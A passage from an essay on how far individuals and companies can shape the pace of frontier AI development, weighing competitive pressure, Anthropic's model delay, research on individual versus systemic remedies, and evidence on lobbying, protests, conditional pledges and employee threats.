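Real gaps between companies are small too. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). While companies discussed pacing in November, OpenAI released its 6.2 models and Google's Gemini Neon was winning praise, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures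 Project says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

People who stress the role of founders reply that competition doesn't determine what companies compete over. OpenAI's early bet on training ever larger language models gave its rivals something to copy, and if a company with other interests had led the field, it might have spent its money on something else. Defenders of the structural view say that computers were getting faster and many people wanted software that could write, so somebody would have made the same bet a little later. The two sides disagree about how much later, as in debates about scientific discoveries.

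Competition also leaves companies some room to choose. Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although nine months earlier it had dropped its pledge to pause alone. Tech Trenches is sceptical, because outsiders can't check the original date or decide when the security work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors didn't expect the six-week delay to cost much, though part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares.

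Jones and Olken's results fit a view between these two. If rivals are a few months behind, an executive can choose to delay by weeks but not by years. A company with a two-year lead would have much more freedom, and so would a government that could make all its companies slow down together. A person's influence therefore depends on both their position and how close their rivals are.

### Does personal effort get in the way of collective action?

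If competition is the problem, rules for everyone seem a better remedy than more effort by individuals. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make a similar, more general argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They distinguish between trying to change individuals' behaviour within a system, for example by encouraging people to eat better, and changing the system itself, for example through taxes and regulation. They think researchers, including themselves, have spent too much time on individual remedies, which usually have small effects.

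They also argue that companies promote individual remedies to avoid regulation. Their best-known example is the oil company BP, which helped popularise the idea of a personal carbon footprint. People who worry about their own footprints may focus less on laws that would restrict oil companies. Similarly, an AI company might prefer that worried people write free tests for its models rather than campaign for mandatory ones.

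There is some experimental evidence for this kind of distraction. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a gentler policy of signing households up for green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the gentler policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. So a volunteer is less likely to weaken support for regulation if she is honest about how little her test can do.

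Collective action consists of individual choices. Somebody has to draft the law, organise the campaign and persuade the first legislator. The July letter was a collective act that a few people arranged and more than 1,000 signed. Chater and Loewenstein don't deny this. They object to asking individuals to solve a problem one by one, and a person who campaigns for a new law isn't doing that.

Whether personal effort distracts from collective action therefore depends on what the person would otherwise do. If the volunteer would have spent her 200 hours watching television, her test takes nothing from a campaign. If she would have used them to persuade 40 people to give ten hours each, the campaign loses 400 hours of work. Personal effort can also help a campaign, as when a test reveals a dangerous fault that campaigners can cite as evidence for a law.

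### What lobbying, protest and pledges achieve

Researchers have used chance to measure the effects of some political action, much as Jones and Olken did. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which of 148 Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

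That is a large effect for a few phone calls, but it may not apply to AI. Few people oppose a bill against bullying, whereas AI companies can spend heavily to oppose a law that would slow them down. And changing one legislator's vote affects whether a bill passes only if the result is close.

Protests are harder to study, because large crowds gather where a cause is already popular. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues got around this by comparing places that had rain on the day of a protest with places that didn't. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and fewer people came where it rained. Places with good weather later had a stronger local movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. Each extra protester led to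 well over one extra Republican vote. The rallies helped start a movement that had a major party to support, so a march by Pause AI might achieve much less.

A conditional pledge, which binds people only if enough others join, removes the risk of acting alone. Tech Trenches describes one that Anthropic had made by June 2026, to slow down if every rival did the same. The condition makes the pledge easy to make but unlikely to take effect. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 33%. If four are enough, the chance rises to 74%, but a company that doesn't join can use the slowdown to catch up.

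Employees can make conditional threats as well. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days. Almost any one of them could have refused to sign without changing the result, but if most had refused, the board would have been in a much stronger position.

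The threat worked partly because the employees risked little by making it. Microsoft had offered them jobs, many owned equity that would lose value if the company collapsed, and investors were also pressing for Altman's return. The board could give them what they wanted in a day. A similar threat meant to make a company slow down would be harder to carry out, because staff who left for a competitor might help it take the lead.
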